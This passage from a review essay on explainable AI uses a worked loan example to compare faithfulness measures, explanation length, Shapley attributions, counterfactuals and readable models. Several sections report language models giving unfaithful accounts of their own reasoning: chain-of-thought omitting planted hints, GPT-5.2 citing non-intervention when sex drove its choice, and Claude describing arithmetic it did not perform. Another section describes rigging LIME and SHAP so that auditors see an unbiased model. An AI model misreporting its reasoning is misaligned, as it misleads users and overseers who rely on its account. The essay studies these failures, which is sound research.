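Researchers can also look for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) found it at rates of up to 13% in models then in commercial use, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Yet these two models mentioned Chen and colleagues' hints less than half the time. The two studies measure different failures, so a model that does very well on one measure can do badly on the other.

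### Predicting new cases

An explanation that correctly reports what mattered should help people predict what the system will do next. An applicant who believes the letter about employment will wrongly expect another year in the job to help in itself.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this into a test for 18 language models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. A model answers a question, for instance whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then has to guess what the first will say about a similar patient. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

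gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that the explanation made predictions worse.

The similar cases differed in at most two features and came from real records, because an earlier method of editing cases had produced medically inconsistent patients. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, every model's explanations helped on average, with gains between 11% and 37%. The gain was only 6.0% for moral dilemmas but 42.8% for predicting diabetes. Some of the shortfall occurs because models sometimes answer the same question differently, which no explanation could fix. Mayne and colleagues estimate that this inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall in the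 two models they checked.

Some explanations made predictions worse. In 5% to 15% of cases, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on and explained that, when the numbers were equal, it followed a principle of not intervening. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men. Someone who had read only the first explanation would have had no reason to suspect that sex mattered. This example doesn't seem typical, though. When the task was to predict people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if education or occupation changed, but not if sex, race or age did. Mayne and colleagues think most failures occur because complicated criteria are hard to describe, rather than because of an attempt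 to hide prejudice.

The test shares a weakness with fidelity, since an explanation can predict well without describing what happened inside the system. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. They emphasize that a model's own explanations were consistently better, which suggests that it has some information about itself. That seems right, but the difference is small. Explanations from a model that saw only the question and the answer provided most of the benefit, perhaps because models tend to rely on the same obvious features. The predictors were also language models, so the experiment doesn't show how much people would learn from the same explanations.

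### All or nothing, or a matter of degree?

Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". An explanation simpler than the system must lose information, so it will fail to match the system's behavior on some inputs, and a determined critic can always find one. They would rather researchers establish when a method is faithful enough to be useful. A method might be faithful enough for classifying film reviews but not for answering questions, or for some kinds of input but not others.

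Barez and colleagues are stricter. They require that the steps be correct and include all the relevant causes, and that the conclusion depend on those steps. But even they don't require the text to match the computation one to one, so the two sides are closer than they sound and mostly disagree about which omissions are tolerable. For the loan scorer, it seems fine to leave out the year at the same address, which added a single point, but not the missed payments, which took off six.

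Some designers try to avoid the problem by making the explanation part of the process that produces the answer. Young describes a method in which a language model translates a question into a computer program, and running the program gives the answer. The program faithfully shows how the answer was computed, but not how the model came to write the program. The method also doesn't work for open-ended questions. Supporters of argument graphs likewise claim that their explanations are faithful by construction, but Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about models described as readable applies to such claims too.

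Measuring faithfulness by degree is useful for comparing methods, but less helpful to a person with one explanation. If 93% of a lender's letters are accurate, an applicant who gets a false one is still misinformed. Mayne and colleagues concede that their measure is an average and may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. The lender could do better by changing the application and running the scorer again to test individual letters, which the applicant usually can't do. Chatbot users can run a similar test by asking again without the detail they suspect swayed the answer, though the answer may also vary by chance.

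### When less than full faithfulness is enough

Users often don't need the whole truth. Besold and Uckelman require only that an explanation approximate it. Sokol and Flach note that a system might explain a diagnosis in less detail to a patient's family than to a doctor, but they warn that simplifying can reduce fidelity. A simplified explanation can still be true. "Mainly your missed payments" accurately simplifies the loan scorer's sum, but "your short time with your employer" would be wrong.

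Even a false explanation can be harmless if the user can check the result. Barez and colleagues describe research into how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One process in the network estimates the sum while others calculate more exactly. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the school method of carrying the one. Someone who only wants the sum can add the numbers and see that 95 is right. Similarly, a reader can check a proof by following its steps, whether or not the model found it that way. But someone who used the model's explanation to work out which sums it is likely to get wrong would be studying a method it didn't use.

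The refused applicant has no such check, and experience may not correct her mistake either. Suppose she believes the letter, stays in her job for two more years and applies again with the same income and the same two missed payments on record. If she hasn't moved, her score is now 3 and the lender approves the loan, which seems to confirm the letter. If she moved closer to work just before applying, her score is 0 and she is further from a loan than when she started, even though she did what the letter implied she should.

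## How much should an explanation say?

Suppose the lender corrects its letters so that everything in them is true. The refused applicant now reads, "We turned you down because you missed two payments." She can understand this at once, but it covers only one of the three inputs. The lender could send the full sum and the pass mark instead, but some applicants would not follow the sum or read it. This is a minor problem with three inputs, but with hundreds, any explanation short enough to use leaves most of them out.

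### How people choose what to mention

People leave out nearly everything when they explain things to each other. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller's review of research from philosophy and psychology, gives the example of a story that the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky wrote about a fatal car crash. The story is only a few paragraphs long but contains more than 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant to the death. People asked to explain such an event usually pick one or two causes.

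Which causes people name depends on what they compare the event with. According to Miller, someone who asks why an event happened wants to know why it happened rather than some other event, called the *foil*. A good answer names a cause that was present in the actual case and absent from the foil. For example, the space shuttle Challenger could not have exploded without oxygen in the air. But oxygen was also present at launches where the shuttle didn't explode, so people name the faulty seals as the cause.

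The same refusal can therefore have different explanations. Suppose the applicant asks why the lender refused her when it approved her neighbour, who has also missed two payments and spent one year at the same address, but earns €45,000. The neighbour's score is 4, and the difference is income. If she asks instead why the lender refused her when it would have approved her a year ago, the difference is the missed payments. Back then she had the same income, had just moved in and had missed no payments, so she would have scored 6. Both answers are short because they leave out what the compared cases have in common.

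People often ask "why?" without giving a foil, the alternative they want the outcome compared with. Miller points out that it doesn't help to assume they mean "why this rather than not this?", because the answer would have to list all the causes. Some philosophers deny that every such question has a hidden foil, since a curious person may want the whole story. A lender that sends everyone the same kind of letter has to guess which foil, if any, each recipient has in mind.

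### When a true reason misleads

People also prefer some kinds of cause to others. When Kahneman and Tversky asked how the crash might have been avoided, participants tended to undo whatever was unusual, such as the victim's decision to take a different route home. In other experiments that Miller reviews, people favoured recent events, actions that someone could control, and behaviour that seems inappropriate. Missed payments fit this description and a modest income doesn't, so someone writing the letter the way people usually explain things would probably pick the missed payments, even if income mattered just as much.

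Here her income did matter. Suppose the lender's average applicant earns €40,000. With that income, our applicant would have scored 3, and the lender would have approved her despite both missed payments. The letter is true but leaves this out, so she may well conclude that her income was fine. She could wait years for the missed payments to drop off her record when a raise of €10,000 would have got her the loan.

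Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, address this kind of mistake, in which users infer something false that the explanation never stated. They propose pairing explanations so that one fills the gaps in the other. In the applicant's case, a second sentence about income would be enough.

The lender may not realize the sentence is needed. In another version of the crash experiment, participants imagined being related to the young truck driver who had hit the victim, and they more often mentally undid something the driver had done. People's view of which cause is important depends partly on whose side they see the event from, and the lender is choosing a cause for someone else.

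### The whole truth or nothing but the truth

A designer can shorten an explanation by leaving out causes or by describing a simpler process than the real one. The second method makes the explanation less faithful. For example, "We refuse anyone who has missed two payments" is no longer than the true letter, but it is false, because the neighbour missed two payments and still got a loan.

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, varied the two separately. Their music recommender started from five artists a participant named and found 15 people with similar taste among 200,000 Last.fm users. It then chose songs by other artists those people listened to, using a vote of 100 decision trees, which are flow charts that sort songs by features such as tempo and loudness.

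The most faithful explanations showed a sample of the real trees. A less faithful version showed one tree trained to copy the result of the vote, and the least faithful showed a tree with a single feature. Kulesza and colleagues varied completeness by showing 5, 10 or all 15 of the similar listeners. The most complete versions also included an overview of the whole process.

The 17 participants had no background in computer science. Each listened to up to eight recommended songs, with the explanations on paper. After each song, they said why they thought the system had picked it. Their score for understanding was the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 10.

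| Faithfulness | Completeness | Understanding | Trust in the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Three of the four best scores | Mostly high |
| Medium | Medium | Mostly among the lowest scores | Between the extremes |
| High | Low | Among the worst scores | Higher than with low faithfulness |
| Low | High | Second-best average | The three lowest ratings |

Kulesza and colleagues had expected the fullest explanations to overwhelm people and the medium version to work best. They concluded instead that completeness mattered more than faithfulness. More people understood how the system chose artists when explanations were more complete, and fewer did when they were more faithful. People who had the detailed trees looked at the other sheets less, so the trees may have drawn their attention away from everything else. People given the real trees had some of the worst scores without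 an overview and the best scores with one.

With four or five people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance. The participants also spent up to two hours with the explanations while a researcher asked them questions, which is more attention than most people give a playlist.

The one-feature explanations reduced trust because some participants could tell that something was wrong. One complained, "It says loudness again," and couldn't see why the system never used energy or anything else. Kulesza and colleagues regard this as a danger of oversimplifying, because people who distrust an explanation may stop reading it. But these explanations were inaccurate, so the participants were right to doubt them, and it would have been worse if they had been convinced.

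The same group nevertheless thought the explanations were the most worth the effort. Kulesza and colleagues therefore suggest giving up some faithfulness, but not completeness, if users find the full version too much work. That may be reasonable for songs, but it seems like bad advice for loans, since a false rule can mislead an applicant as the letter about employment did.

### Testing whether people understood

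We can measure understanding more easily by asking people to predict the system's output for a new or altered case, as Mayne and colleagues asked language models to do. If we already know the explanation is faithful, wrong answers suggest that it was too hard to follow or left out something people needed. Our applicant could guess from the short letter that one fewer missed payment would help, but not that moving house would lower her score by a point. With the formula, she could work out both.

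*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model. For some, the model used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. For others, it used eight, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Half of those with a model could see its formula, which in the two-feature version added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. The rest saw only its predictions. The models gave the same rounded predictions for the ordinary apartments, so only the presentation differed.

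In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. Those who saw the eight-feature formula did worse than everyone else, including people who saw no formula. So a complete and perfectly faithful explanation helped people predict the model when it was short and seems to have hindered them when it was long.

But understanding the model better didn't help people use it better. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the short formula followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature version's predictions. Participants would have done better on average by accepting the model's prices.

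Seeing the formula also made one serious error harder to correct. The researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model overpriced because it added the full value of each bathroom. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels.

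In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they knew there was a model, and the harm disappeared. The fourth had 800 participants, some of whom saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The formula again made people worse at correcting the error when they saw no warning, but there was no significant difference when they did.

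Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, with the numbers in the formula distracting people from the odd layout. The last experiment fits that account but doesn't settle it, because a warning that points straight at the problem would help people whatever had distracted them. A formula with two features also isn't much information. Perhaps people who learn the formula also start to think like the model. In a pilot study, people who saw the short formula made estimates closer to the model's prediction before seeing that prediction. Thinking like the model would help them predict its output but make its mistakes harder to notice.

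### Cutting details and grouping them

Designers can shorten an explanation without making it false by dropping details that make no difference or by grouping details that have the same effect. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, tested both on nearly 100 people. Participants learned invented rules about flowers, mushrooms and cacti, such as which flowers have a scent. For each of the three groups, they read two examples with explanations and then classified six new cases without explanations.

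Suppose a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water and has a head larger than its leaf. If all the flowers in the experiment have spiky leaves, an explanation of why one has a scent can leave them out. If flowers that live in water and flowers that live in mud both need water, the explanation can use "water or mud" instead of naming one habitat.

Grouping details improved accuracy compared with the full explanations, whether or not the researchers also removed details. Removing details did not significantly improve accuracy, but people given explanations with both changes answered faster than those given the full explanations or only grouped details. The accuracy finding needs replication because the overall test barely reached significance (p = 0.049) and the groups were very uneven in size.

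Participants in all four groups rated the explanations about equally useful, and their confidence didn't differ significantly either. A designer who relied on those ratings would have missed the improvement.

Whether an explanation can safely omit a detail depends on which cases will come up. Someone who learned the shorter rule would misclassify the first flower they saw without spiky leaves. A lender whose applicants had all spent one year at their address could leave length of residence out of its letters, but the omission would mislead someone who had lived in the same place for ten years.

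### Offering more detail on request

If no single length suits everyone, the system can start with a short explanation and let people open a longer one. Nielsen's *Progressive Disclosure* describes the general technique, in which an interface shows the most important options first and specialized ones on request. Nielsen argues that beginners then learn faster and make fewer errors, while experts need only one extra click. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's formula until the user asks for it, though they did not test this.

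In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) gave 32 people either summaries or detailed descriptions of the data a system had learned from, with or without layers (sections that opened on request). The detailed descriptions took more mental effort, but people preferred them and rated the systems as fairer, more trustworthy and easier to understand. Layers did not reliably reduce the effort, but they made people feel that they had learned more.

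It is unclear how much participants learned. In *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (Anik and Bunt, 2026), the same researchers warn that detail can make people feel they understand a system better than they do. They had asked participants to list each system's strengths and weaknesses, but found the answers hard to mark because people could draw different, equally defensible conclusions from the same facts. Participants also read some parts of the detailed descriptions and skipped others. Even the full detail took only moderate mental effort (3.5 on a scale of 1 to 7), so layers might help more with exhausting explanations.

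Layers also depend on the user knowing there is something to look for. The applicant who thinks she was refused only for missed payments has little reason to click "more details". In the music experiment, people rarely consulted the overview, although half of those who did later described the process correctly. It seems safer to mention in the short version that income also counted, and to leave only the arithmetic for the second layer.

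### Saying what is missing and where the explanation holds

Sokol and Flach include this among their requirements. They want an explanation to come with the conditions under which it holds, and with the importance of each factor, since the order of a list rarely shows which matters most. They also suggest measuring how widely an explanation applies:

support = cases to which the explanation applies ÷ all cases

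The lender could write, "You missed two payments. With your time at this address, we would still have approved you if you earned €40,000 or more." The second sentence is short, and it corrects the false impression that income didn't matter. If 50 of the lender's 1,000 applicants had also spent one year at their address, missed two payments and earned less than €40,000, the explanation would have a support of 5%, meaning it would cover 5% of applicants. A loan officer who saw that figure would know not to treat the explanation as a general rule.

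Sokol and Flach also note that exact thresholds can help people game the system. They suggest vaguer wording, such as "slightly more", as a partial remedy. But such wording is much less useful to an honest applicant who needs to know whether a raise would be enough.

Sokol and Flach collected their requirements from earlier research and did not test whether meeting them helps users. Anik and Bunt propose labels that state what an explanation is for and what it can't show, but they haven't tested these either. The older experiments give some reason to doubt general notices. Every participant in the music study had a complete list of the song features the recommender could use, yet all of them assumed at some point that it used something else, such as the singer's tone of voice. One person read the list several times and still asked about lyrics.

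The warning about the apartment worked better, perhaps because it appeared next to the unusual case and described what was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to find such cases. This would help only with the cases that the second model detected.

### Fitting the detail to the person

Besold and Uckelman argue that an explanation has to suit the person asking. If so, the right amount of detail also differs between people. An applicant who works in a bank may need only the three inputs and their weights, while another may first need to know what the lender counts as a missed payment.

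This argument rests on examples rather than a test, and it is harder to apply than it sounds. Sokol and Flach point out that a system can tailor an explanation only if it has some information about what the user knows and believes. They also want explanations to be both new to the user and consistent with what the user already believes, and these aims can conflict. For example, an applicant who is sure that her income was high enough may find a letter that truthfully cites her income less convincing than one that mentions only her missed payments.

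Tailoring explanations to what people like is easier but can backfire. In Tintarev and Masthoff's camera experiment, the explanations that people preferred helped them less. When the system doesn't know enough about the user, Sokol and Flach recommend starting with a simple explanation and letting the user adjust it, including by choosing a different foil. Even with exact data on the applicant's income, the lender can't know that she is comparing herself with her neighbour unless she has a way to say so.

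## How do the common one-way methods work, and what does each leave out?

Most explanation methods are one-way. The system delivers an explanation and the exchange ends, so the applicant has no chance to mention her neighbour. Five one-way methods are common, and each would tell her something different about the same refusal.

| Method | What the refused applicant might read |
|---|---|
| Similar cases | We also refused the two past applicants most like you. |
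| Feature attribution | Compared with our average applicant, you lost 2 points on income, 3 on missed payments and 2 on time at your address. |
| Counterfactual | With €10,000 more income, you would have got the loan. |
| Readable model | Score = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments + years at address. We approve scores of 3 or more. |
| Text written by a language model | Your recent missed payments and modest income made this loan too risky for us. |

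The first four can all be true. The last is nearly true, but "recent" is made up, because the formula doesn't use the dates of the missed payments.

### Similar users and items

Many older recommenders predict how much a viewer will like a film from the ratings of people with similar taste:

predicted rating = sum of (similarity × rating) ÷ sum of similarities

Suppose three people, with similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 to the viewer, rated a film 5, 4 and 2. The prediction is (4.5 + 2.4 + 1) ÷ 2 = 3.95, and the system can explain it by showing the three ratings. The explanation is faithful, because those ratings produced the number, and almost anyone can understand it. But the viewer doesn't see how the system measured similarity or learn anything about the film.

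Many newer recommenders represent each user and item as a long list of learned numbers and never identify a group of similar people. For these systems, "People like you enjoyed this" is a post-hoc explanation and may have little to do with why a film was recommended.

The same is true of the loan scorer, which uses no data about other applicants. The two refused applicants in the table might have had the same income and missed payments as our applicant, but one might have had two years at their address (a score of 2) and the other none (a score of 0). The sentence about them is accurate, but it doesn't identify which of their shared traits led to the refusals. The choice of those two applicants also depends on what counts as similar. If a year at an address counts for more than €15,000 of income, the closest match is the neighbour, whom the lender approved.

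### Feature attribution

A feature attribution divides the difference between an output and some baseline among the inputs. Suppose the lender's average applicant earns €40,000, has missed one payment and has lived at the same address for three years. That applicant scores 2 × 4 − 3 × 1 + 3 = 8. Ours scored 1, so there is a gap of −7 to account for:

income: 2 × (3 − 4) = −2

missed payments: −3 × (2 − 1) = −3

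years at address: 1 × (1 − 3) = −2

This is easy because each input adds its own points regardless of the others. In most learned models, the effect of one input depends on the rest, so its share depends on the order in which the inputs are considered. The usual solution is the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint cost among the players who caused it. The players join one at a time, in every possible order, and each pays the average of the costs they added. For the loan, the method starts with the baseline application, switches the inputs to the applicant's values one by one, and records how far the score moves each time.

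Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give the formula:

share of input i = sum over every S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is any set of inputs that doesn't include i, and |S| is its size. In the simplest version, v(S) is the score of an application with the applicant's values for the inputs in S and the baseline's values for the others. The first bracket is the fraction of joining orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i, and the second is the amount i adds to the score when it joins them. For the loan scorer, the order makes no difference, and the shares are the −2, −3 and −2 above.

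The number of sets doubles with every extra input and passes a billion at 30 inputs, so programs usually estimate the shares from a sample of the sets. The best-known program, SHAP, compares the applicant with a sample of real cases, called the background data, rather than with a single baseline. A popular alternative, LIME, makes randomly altered copies of the application, runs the system on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting copies close to the original more heavily.

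Attributions cover every input, so they are more complete than a letter that mentions only missed payments. But they leave out the pass mark and the rule that combines the inputs. An applicant who sees "−3 for missed payments" can't tell whether one fewer missed payment would have been enough to pass.

### The choice of baseline

The attributions also depend heavily on what the lender compares her with.

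| Compared with | Their score | Income | Missed payments | Years at address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average applicant | 8 | −2 | −3 | −2 |
| Her neighbour | 4 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| An application with zero in every box | 0 | +6 | −6 | +1 |

Every row is correct, but her income counts against her in two of them and in her favour in the other. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) calls the choice of baseline somewhat arbitrary and warns that a neutral one may not exist. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) proposes choosing the background data to fit the contrast the person is asking about. That seems right, and it is the problem of the missing foil again. A lender that can't find out whom the applicant is comparing herself to could at least print the baseline next to the numbers, since "You lost 2 points on income" means very little without it.

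Supporters of Shapley values often cite a theorem that no other rule has certain attractive properties, such as that the shares add up to the total and a player who contributes nothing gets nothing. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that the theorem doesn't settle what v(S) should be. One popular version sets it to the average output among cases that match the applicant on the inputs in S. This can give credit to an input that the model never uses.

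Suppose again that everyone in the lender's records has spent as long with their employer as at their address, and that neither is related to income or missed payments. People with one year in their job then score 2 points lower on average than all applicants, because they have also spent only one year at their address. Whichever of the two inputs is added first gets the whole −2 and the other gets nothing, so on average each gets −1. A Shapley value would therefore support the false letter about her short time in her job. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same fault when explaining a simple model trained on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model ignored seven of its ten inputs, but all seven got non-zero attributions, which became zero with an explicit baseline.

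### Attributions that change or mislead

Another problem is that estimating the shares from a sample can produce different explanations for the same decision. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP repeatedly on the same model and person. In one example, based on German credit data, the model confidently refused a loan. On one run, the top three reasons were the credit amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. On another, which differed only in SHAP's random sampling, they were savings, checking account and credit history.

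That example is worse than usual. For the same type of model and the same data, the input that generally came first did so in about 96–97% of runs. On a much larger credit dataset it did so in only 70.2%, and two runs named different top reasons in 42.9% of comparisons. Replacing the random sample with a fixed summary of the data made the runs agree much better with each other, but they then often disagreed with SHAP's results on the full data. (The summary is in effect a different baseline.)

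Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting how much the results vary. In their tests, 9,000 explanations took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds each, so a lender could do five runs for one refusal letter in less than a minute. But the lender would then have to explain in the letter why the top reason isn't certain, which is hard to do briefly.

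Lenders can also rig attributions. LIME and SHAP both work by running the system on altered applications, which often look unlike real ones. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that exploits this. A detector trained to distinguish real cases from altered ones sends the real cases to a biased model and the altered ones to an unbiased model. Real people therefore get the biased decisions, while the explanation mostly describes the unbiased model.

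In a test on German credit data, the biased model decided by gender alone, and the harmless one used the loan rate as a percentage of income. LIME ranked the loan rate first for 91% of the applicants held back for testing, and SHAP ranked it above gender for 85%. The rigged program reproduced all the biased decisions when built to fool LIME, but only 80% of those on the credit data when built to fool SHAP. The trick also needs a good detector. In tests on data about criminal defendants, both methods exposed the model's use of race when the detector was poor.

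An auditor who changed only the gender on real applications would probably catch this lender, because the altered forms would still look real. Researchers are also working on more robust attribution methods, as in *SHLIME* (2025). But a list of attributions that shows no bias isn't good evidence that a model is fair if its owner has a reason to hide something and auditors can't inspect the model itself.

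### Counterfactuals

Our applicant is two points short of a loan, and a counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have closed that gap. There are three simple ones:

one missed payment fewer: 2 × 3 − 3 × 1 + 1 = 4

€10,000 more income: 2 × 4 − 3 × 2 + 1 = 3

two more years at her address: 2 × 3 − 3 × 2 + 3 = 3

These counterfactuals are consistent with the attributions of −2, −3 and −2. The attributions explain why she scored seven points below the average applicant, while the counterfactuals show how she could have gained the two points she needed for approval. If she reads the attributions as a list of things to fix, she will think she has to fix all three, when any one would have been enough. If she reads only the counterfactual about income, she won't learn that her missed payments lowered her score more than her income did.

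The lender could apply Shapley values to the refusal instead of the score. If the average applicant's three inputs are switched to hers one at a time, the decision changes only at the last switch, so the method attributes a third of the refusal to each input. Missed payments then count no more than the other two inputs, even though they mattered most to her score.

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) argue in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* that this difference is a reason to explain decisions with counterfactuals. They define a counterfactual explanation as a set of inputs that is *causal* and *irreducible*. A set is causal if setting its inputs to a chosen value, such as the average, changes the decision. It is irreducible if changing only some of those inputs doesn't. Income, missed payments and years at address each meet both conditions alone. Income and missed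 payments together are causal but not irreducible, because changing either one is enough to change the decision.

Their main example uses three unnamed yes-or-no inputs, but it fits a bank that checks card payments for fraud. Suppose the bank computes

score = foreign + casino + 10 × foreign × large + 10 × casino × large

where each word counts as 1 if it describes the payment and 0 if not. The bank blocks any payment that scores 1 or more. A large payment at a foreign casino scores 22. With an ordinary payment as the baseline, the Shapley calculation is:

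| Joining order | Foreign | Casino | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign, casino, large | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Foreign, large, casino | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| Casino, foreign, large | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Casino, large, foreign | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| Large, foreign, casino | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Large, casino, foreign | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Average | 6 | 6 | 10 |

The size of the payment gets the largest share, although it has no effect on the decision. The bank blocks all foreign payments and all casino payments, whatever their size, and no others. A customer who read these attributions might try a smaller amount and have the payment blocked again.

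Attributing the decision rather than the score removes this error, and foreign and casino then get half each. But they would also get half each if the bank blocked only payments that were both foreign and to a casino. Under that rule, using a casino at home would have avoided the block, which it wouldn't under the bank's real rule. The attributions are therefore identical for two rules that counterfactuals distinguish. Fernández-Loría and colleagues don't blame attribution methods for this, since their inventors designed them to explain predictions. A loan officer who wants to know why a score is unusually low may still find them more useful than counterfactuals.

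Counterfactuals leave out much more. Each is a single true sentence about the system and gives no information about the inputs it doesn't mention. There are usually many to choose from. For example, €5,000 more income plus one more year at the same address would also bring the applicant's score to 3. With many inputs, trying every combination takes too long, so the search method of Fernández-Loría and colleagues starts with the changes that move the score most and adds others until the decision changes.

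The shortest counterfactual may be useless. For example, a system might warn a man that he has a high risk of a heart attack. The explanation "You would not have got this warning if you were a woman" would be true but give him nothing to do. The designer can therefore assign a penalty to each change, so that the search looks first at things such as daily habits. The designer still makes the choice, and a lender could pick the counterfactual that suits it best.

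A counterfactual is easy to understand and test, and because it is practical, it is also attractive as a legal remedy. But it describes how the system decides and doesn't predict what will happen in the future. The applicant would have got the loan if she had lived at her address for two more years, but she will get it in two years only if her other details stay the same and the lender still uses the formula.

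### Models readable in themselves

The lender could use a readable model instead of explaining an unreadable one. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, thinks lenders, courts and hospitals should do this. She calls the common belief that it would reduce accuracy a myth, at least for data that come as a table with meaningful columns, such as loan records. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the results helped much more than the choice of algorithm, because it let the team find and correct mistakes in the data.

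Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person, so if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half the forms will contain an error. According to Rudin, three if-then rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as well as COMPAS does. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current charge is. She suspects that many judges don't know this, though they would see it immediately if they were using three written rules instead.

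Like Jacovi and Goldberg, she argues that a simplified explanation of a model must sometimes be wrong. If it is wrong in a tenth of cases, the user can't tell which ones.

This is a strong argument against simple stand-ins for a whole model, but it doesn't apply to every kind of explanation. The statement "With €10,000 more income, you would have got the loan" is incomplete, but it can be exactly true of a network that nobody can read, and the lender can confirm it by running the network once more with the higher income.

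Fernández-Loría and colleagues also object that replacing the model isn't always possible, especially when a system combines several models, and that a readable model doesn't necessarily make each decision easy to explain. The eight-feature formula in the apartment experiments was readable but left people worse at predicting the model's output, and Nunes and Jannach note that non-experts often couldn't follow the rules of early expert systems. Rudin would probably reply that such models aren't readable enough, since she suggests keeping them to a handful of elements.

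Readable models can cost a company money. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?*, cite a field experiment in which restricting a company to readable policies reduced its profits by 7.5%, or 23 cents per customer. There is also no readable substitute for a chatbot. But for credit and bail decisions, where the inputs are a few dozen facts about a person, whoever wants to use an unreadable model should probably have to justify it. Rudin expects the main obstacle to be commercial, because a company can charge for each prediction from a secret program but not for three rules that anyone can copy.

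### Explanations learned from reviews

Language models can turn any of this into fluent sentences, but the content needs a source. A model that explains its own answer may leave out what influenced it, as the planted-hint experiments showed. Researchers on recommender systems instead used the huge number of reviews that customers write. They trained models to predict a customer's rating of an item and, at the same time, to write the review the customer might give it, then presented the generated review as the explanation for the recommendation.

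A review gives a customer's opinion after a visit or purchase, not the system's reason for recommending the place or product. The usual comparison of generated text with real reviews doesn't reveal this problem, because it mostly counts shared words. Xie, McAuley and Majumder (2022), in *On Faithfulness and Coherence of Language Explanations for Recommendation Systems*, imagine a customer who loved a place for its "great service" and a model that writes "great cookies". The text scores well because only one word is different, even though it gives the wrong reason.

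They tested four such models on reviews of films, hotels and restaurants. In one test, another program rewrote positive reviews as negative ones, and they checked which version had the higher probability under the model. If the text is connected to the prediction of a high rating, the positive version should be more probable. Guessing would pick the positive version 50% of the time. For a model called PETER, the positive version was more probable in 60.3% of cases for films, 47.3% for hotels and 49.4% for restaurants. For PEPLER, which uses a larger language model, the figures were 70.0% for films and 63.3% for hotels but only 21.0% for restaurants, and its rating predictions were worse.

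In another test, each model had to find the real review among 100 others edited to mention the same topic. The score is 1 divided by the rank of the real review, averaged over all cases. Random ranking would score about 5%, and always ranking the real review fourth would score 25%. The models scored between about 7% and 26%, so they were weak at matching text to the right item.

These tests are indirect, since a model may assign a sentence a low probability just because its wording is odd. The generated reviews also generally matched the predicted ratings in tone. But results so close to guessing are hard to explain if the text gives the system's reasons.

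### Writing from the system's own inputs

*FIRE* (Sani, Meskin and colleagues, 2025) tries to fix this by choosing the reasons before writing the text. A language model reads past reviews and extracts what each customer needs, such as quiet rooms, and what each item offers. The program groups similar phrases and counts how often each group occurs. A separate model uses these counts to predict whether the customer will like the item, feel neutral or dislike it, and SHAP identifies the counts that influenced the prediction most. The language model then receives the names of those counts and the prediction, and writes an explanation of 20 to 30 words.

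FIRE's recommendations were about as accurate as those of the older systems. Its F1 scores (a combined measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect) were 0.73 for hotels, 0.72 for films and 0.65 for restaurants, compared with 0.74, 0.72 and 0.63 for the best of the others. Its text was much less repetitive. For hotels, 99% of FIRE's sentences were unique, compared with 8% of PETER's.

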